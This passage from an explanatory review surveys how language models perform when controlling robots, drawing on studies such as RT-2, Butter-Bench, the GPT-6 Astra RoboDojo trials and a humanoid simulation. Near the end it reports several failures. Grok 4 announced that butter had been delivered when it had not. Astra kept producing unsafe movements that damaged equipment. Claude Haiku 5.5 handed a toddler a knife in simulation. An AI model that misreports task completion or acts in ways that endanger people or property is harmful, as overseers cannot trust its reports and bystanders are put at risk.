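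4. Ordinary software calculates which joint angles will put the gripper there, and the motors turn the joints.
5. The camera takes another picture, and the loop starts again.

RT-2 divides the range of each movement into 256 steps. If the gripper could move up to 5 centimetres either way, for example, each step would be about 0.4 millimetres, which is fine enough to pick up a banana. Speed was a bigger problem, because the largest version, with 55 billion parameters, could output only one to three commands a second. Newer models such as π0, by the company Physical Intelligence, add a second network that produces short bursts of smooth movement.

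Anthony Brohan and colleagues at Google reported that RT-2 succeeded at 62 per cent of tasks involving unfamiliar objects or surroundings, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor, which had learned much less from the web. But the robot learned no new movements from the web data. It could use what it had learned online to work out which object to pick up, but could reach for it only in ways that resembled its training demonstrations. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics, an early sign of what large models might do there after years of further work.

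### Animal tests and a butter delivery

A language model with no robot training can also steer a body if it has simple commands to use. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tried this in Animal-AI, a simulated arena with tasks based on laboratory tests for animals. The player is a ball that must collect food, in the form of green and yellow balls, and avoid red zones. The easiest level requires only going to the food. Harder levels require remembering food that has gone out of sight or using an object as a tool.

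The team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro three attempts at each of 40 tasks that 59 children aged 6 to 10 had already done. The models passed some tasks on the two easiest levels and very few on the harder ones, and the children did better on every level. The models never outperformed the ten best entries to a 2019 competition either, although those programs had trained in the arena. On several of the hardest levels the competition programs failed almost as often as the models, so the scores there are weak evidence of which was better.

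The controls put the models at a disadvantage. A model could order a turn of 180 degrees, but it received only one picture, after the turn was over, so it could miss a ball it had turned past. It could also send at most 30 sets of commands per task, while the children steered continuously. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that on some tasks steering may have been harder than the problem itself.

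*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) avoided most of that difficulty by using a real robot with wheels, a camera and no arms. The models could send the robot to a point on a map, take photographs and exchange messages with people. The job was to deliver butter to someone in a building, and the team also tested parts of it separately. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for the best model, a related Google model with extra training for robots, and three people who operated the robot remotely.

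| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Work out which one contains butter | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the recipient confirms the pick-up | 20 | 0 | 67 |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Make the whole delivery | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 40 | 27 | 95 |

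Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 37 per cent, GPT-5 averaged 30 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick averaged 7 per cent. None of the models detected that the recipient had gone. Grok 4 reported that the butter had arrived and, six seconds later, sent the robot back to its charger. Claude turned the robot back and forth to get a better view of a bag until it became disoriented.

The people used the same commands as the models and did not know the layout of the building, so the robot's wheels and camera were good enough for the job. The models lacked judgement and a sense of space. The people had acquired theirs by growing up with bodies, which fits the developmental claim but does not rule out a model acquiring them another way. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

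### GPT-6 Astra

The best evidence that a general model can control a body comes from tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn, Astra received three camera images and the position of each gripper, then output the next position for each. Software converted these positions into joint movements. The system used no other trained network, and the team did not train Astra for the tasks.

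Astra succeeded in 22.5 per cent of 2,100 attempts, more than any of the 40 robot-trained controllers on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, scored 19.3 per cent. Their strengths were very different:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Unfamiliar conditions | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
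| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

On a task that involved solving an equation, Astra succeeded 40 per cent of the time and no robot-trained controller ever succeeded. When the task was inserting tubes into a rack, Astra always failed and DM0.5 succeeded 59 per cent of the time. *VICTR* (2026), which includes a small trial of Astra on a two-armed robot, similarly reports that Astra planned well but robot-trained controllers were better at carrying out the movements.

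Astra could also cope with changes to its senses and controls. Zhang and colleagues retested it on eight pick-up problems it had already solved. It solved all eight when they turned the camera pictures upside down, and four when they reversed the directions of the coordinates it used to move the grippers. In one of those four, it noted that it had had forwards and backwards the wrong way round. This small trial is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument that a general learner might need only a little experience of a new body.

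It is less clear that Astra learned without a body. Two other language models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, used the same controls and succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time, so something changed between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Astra. *具身智能，变天了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication Huxiu, reports that the bank Nomura estimates OpenAI has bought about 10 million hours of data on physical activity, or about 70 per cent of the American market. By LeCun's count of waking hours, that equals the combined experience of more than 600 four-year-olds. The estimate does not show how much of the data was used to train Astra.

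Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) gives indirect evidence of special training. Playground, a company that ranks robot controllers, compared 21 language models and found that those that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots (correlation 0.81). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was 382 points above the rating that its coding scores predicted. On Playground's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of beating a rival by ten, so this advantage multiplied them by:

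10^(382/400) ≈ 9

Playground believes that laboratories are now training their general models for robots, but says its public results cannot establish the cause. If Playground is right, Astra's success does not show what a model can learn from text and pictures alone. GPT-5.5 is closer to a test of that, and it could hardly control a robot.

### How much movement data helps

Because movement data is scarce, developers need to know how quickly performance improves as they collect more. Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, using more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance in new places with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects used in training, which means that each doubling removed a similar fraction of the remaining shortfall.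 Once each place had enough demonstrations, adding more there made little difference.

Varied demonstrations were more useful than repeated ones. Four people spent an afternoon collecting demonstrations in many different places, and on two tasks the resulting controllers succeeded about 90 per cent of the time in unfamiliar places. That is very little data for a new skill, though each controller learned only one. Companies report similar trends with much larger collections. Generalist, an American robotics company, said in 2025 that its GEN-0 model had trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation and that performance improved predictably with more data, but the company measured this itself.

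*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) notes that specialised robot models, which are trained on movements, generalise poorly to tasks and surroundings unlike those in their training data. Combining one with a general model can help both. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested this on RoboDojo by pairing Astra with π0.5, a robot-trained controller that succeeded only 6.9 per cent of the time alone. The controller proposed movements, and Astra accepted, changed or rejected them. In some versions, Astra first studied demonstrations of the task and wrote notes and programs for itself, without any change to its parameters.

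| | Astra alone | Astra checking π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 15.6% | 25.8% |
| Notes from demonstrations | 29.7% | 54.2% |

Studying demonstrations added 14 points when Astra worked alone and 28 points when it checked the other controller's movements. The interaction, in the sense used for the imaginary test of bodies and processing, is therefore:

(54.2 − 25.8) − (29.7 − 15.6) ≈ 14

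Some of this could come from a difference in how many movements Astra checked at a time. But much of the benefit came from Astra watching what π0.5 did and correcting it. When Astra only set goals and left π0.5 to carry them out unchecked, the pair succeeded just 5.8 per cent of the time.

How a model learns from demonstrations also matters. When Zhang and colleagues simply showed Astra one example of each task, its success rate fell from 22.9 to 17.9 per cent, perhaps because it copied positions that were wrong for the new scene.

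All these results count against the idea that a body is only an output device, because information about movement helps even a model trained on most of what people have written, particularly with precise tasks. The results do not show that this information has to come from the model's own body, since people made the demonstrations.

### One controller for a thousand bodies

Researchers can also increase the number of bodies a controller trains on. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Bo Ai, Liu Dai and colleagues (2025) generated about a thousand simulated robots with two, four or six legs and varied proportions and joints. They trained individual controllers to walk using different numbers of these bodies, then tested them on bodies they had never used.

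Controllers trained on more bodies walked better with new bodies, and adding bodies helped more than adding practice with the same ones. The best controller also worked on two real robots, a four-legged one and a humanoid, without any practice on them.

This experiment scaled the number of bodies a controller was trained on. Chollet had argued that a brain made for one body might never learn to control a very different one. A controller trained on only one body may well have that problem, but one trained on hundreds apparently learns something about walking that does not depend on the details of the legs. The experiment tested only walking, so it does not show whether training on many bodies would make a system better at anything else.

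### Whether robot training improves reasoning

Most published measurements suggest that training a language model on physical data worsens its non-physical abilities. Jin Ge, who runs a Chinese robotics company, told Huxiu that it improves them, but he gave no measurements. If the improvement extended to tasks involving contracts and equations, it would be the best evidence yet that a body contributes to general intelligence.

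Danny Driess and colleagues at Google (2023) built PaLM-E by training language models on robot planning as well as on pictures and text. The smallest version, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87 per cent of its earlier performance at generating language, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost about 4 per cent. Training changes the same connections that store what a network has already learned, so new learning can overwrite old. A larger network evidently has more room for both.

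In *ChatVLA*, Zhongyi Zhou and colleagues (2025) also found that models trained on robot data became much worse at ordinary conversation about pictures. Much of this ability returned after some more training on pictures and text, so the robot training had disrupted it more than erased it. The Butter-Bench results also fit this pattern, since Gemini ER 1.5, which was trained for robots, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the difference was only 8 successes against 12, with five attempts at each of six tasks. The two models may also differ in size, as Google has not said which version of Gemini it adapted for robots.

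There is some evidence that models benefit from practice in simple games. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), Yunfei Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by trial and error on arcade games such as Snake, and it got better at mathematics problems with diagrams, although this training included no mathematics. The games let the model interact with an environment but hardly gave it a body, so the result fits Ma and Narayanan's emphasis on interaction.

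Playground's figures suggest that the benefit of robot training for other work, if there is one, is small. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the robot rating rose by 317 points, which multiplies the model's odds of winning by about six, while its average position on coding tests rose only from the 79th percentile to the 86th. Google's Gemini 4 models gained a lot in coding and little in robotics. However, a model near the top of a ranking has little room to rise, and many other things changed between versions.

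This evidence is not decisive. A proper test would take two copies of one large model, train one on robot data and the other on the same amount of new text or video, and compare them on tasks with no physical content. The studies that found damage used models much smaller than today's or trained them on a narrow range of robot data, so a very large model trained on a better mixture might still benefit.

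### General-purpose robots in late 2026

Specialised robots do a great deal of factory work, but no robot can yet take over an ordinary household's chores. General models are improving quickly at controlling robots but are still slow, expensive and unreliable. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ratings, ahead of every controller built for robots. But the leading model finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground calculates that within a year the model would finish nine in ten of these tasks if progress continued at the pace since September, and about a quarter of them if it continued at the pace of the past two years.

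Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with a camera in its head and three-fingered hands. For each task, a model had five practice attempts, then faced ten new scenes with only the notes and programs it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra had perfect scores at playing a given tune on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. This pattern is consistent with Moravec's observation that everyday perception and movement are harder to give machines than abstract reasoning.

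On real robots, performance depends heavily on the task. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports trials on eight robots, from single arms to a humanoid, in which GPT-6 Astra was given no demonstrations. It succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects. One robot folded cloth in 2 of 4 attempts, another completed 9 of 23 searches of its surroundings, and three robots failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. Zhang and colleagues had to stop their own tests on real robots because Astra kept generating unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment.

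Slow decision-making seriously limits these models outside the laboratory. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that Astra took 18.56 seconds to decide on each action, and that putting pens into a holder took four hours and cost $55. A BMW production line allows 37 seconds to load a part, which would give Astra time for about two decisions.

### Hardware, data or intelligence

When a robot fails at a task, letting a person control it is one way to find out whether the hardware is to blame. The people who delivered the butter showed that the robot could do the job. Demonstrations provide similar evidence for robot arms, because a person who guides an arm through folding a towel shows that the arm can fold one.

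A controller learns less about using cameras from such demonstrations, because the person usually watches the arm directly. In one of the Astra trials, a single arm had to put a flower into a vase. The flower blocked the wrist camera's view of the vase's mouth, and the arm dropped the flower beside the vase. On a robot with two arms, Astra moved the free arm until its camera had a view of the opening, and then put the flower in. Human operators rarely have a reason to move a camera like this, so a controller trained on their demonstrations would have had little opportunity to learn it.

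When a general model fails and a robot-trained controller succeeds with the same arms, as happened with the tubes, the most likely explanation is that the general model was trained on too little movement data. The controller had learned from examples how to line up a tube with a hole, but it was not more intelligent in any general sense, since it could not have solved the equation. The way a model sends commands can also limit its performance. When Astra had to specify joint angles instead of gripper positions, its success rate with the same arms fell from 15.6 to 9.7 per cent.

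Slow decisions are a limit on processing. A model that took 18 seconds to decide could not keep a humanoid upright, so in the humanoid trials Astra chose where to go and separate, faster controllers moved the legs. Fellous and colleagues describe a similar division in people, whose spinal cords respond within milliseconds while the cortex plans much further ahead. Relying on fast controllers does not indicate low intelligence. Faster chips or smaller models could shorten the delay, but a robot that depends on a distant data centre will still stop when its connection fails.

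Other failures look more like limits of intelligence. In one simulated task, Astra put away a laptop and hung a pair of headphones on their stand, then went back to adjust an earcup and pulled them off. In another, it treated a mug as hung because the handle and the peg overlapped in the picture, and the mug ended up on the table. It sometimes left a refrigerator open after using it. Extra time helped with many tasks. With ten times the usual number of steps, and notes from demonstrations, Astra's success rate on RoboDojo reached 82 per cent. Extra time helped much less with navigating to a long series of destinations, where Astra lost track of its plan.

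In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) compared five Claude models' answers to written scenarios with their behaviour when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. The written answers were nearly always safe, but Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs when it controlled the robot. The researchers chose scenarios to provoke failures, so such mistakes would be rarer in ordinary use. They mainly attribute the mistakes to the models' failure to understand their surroundings. The models may know that toddlers should not have knives, but they still have to recognise, from a robot's camera, what they are holding and who is in front of them.
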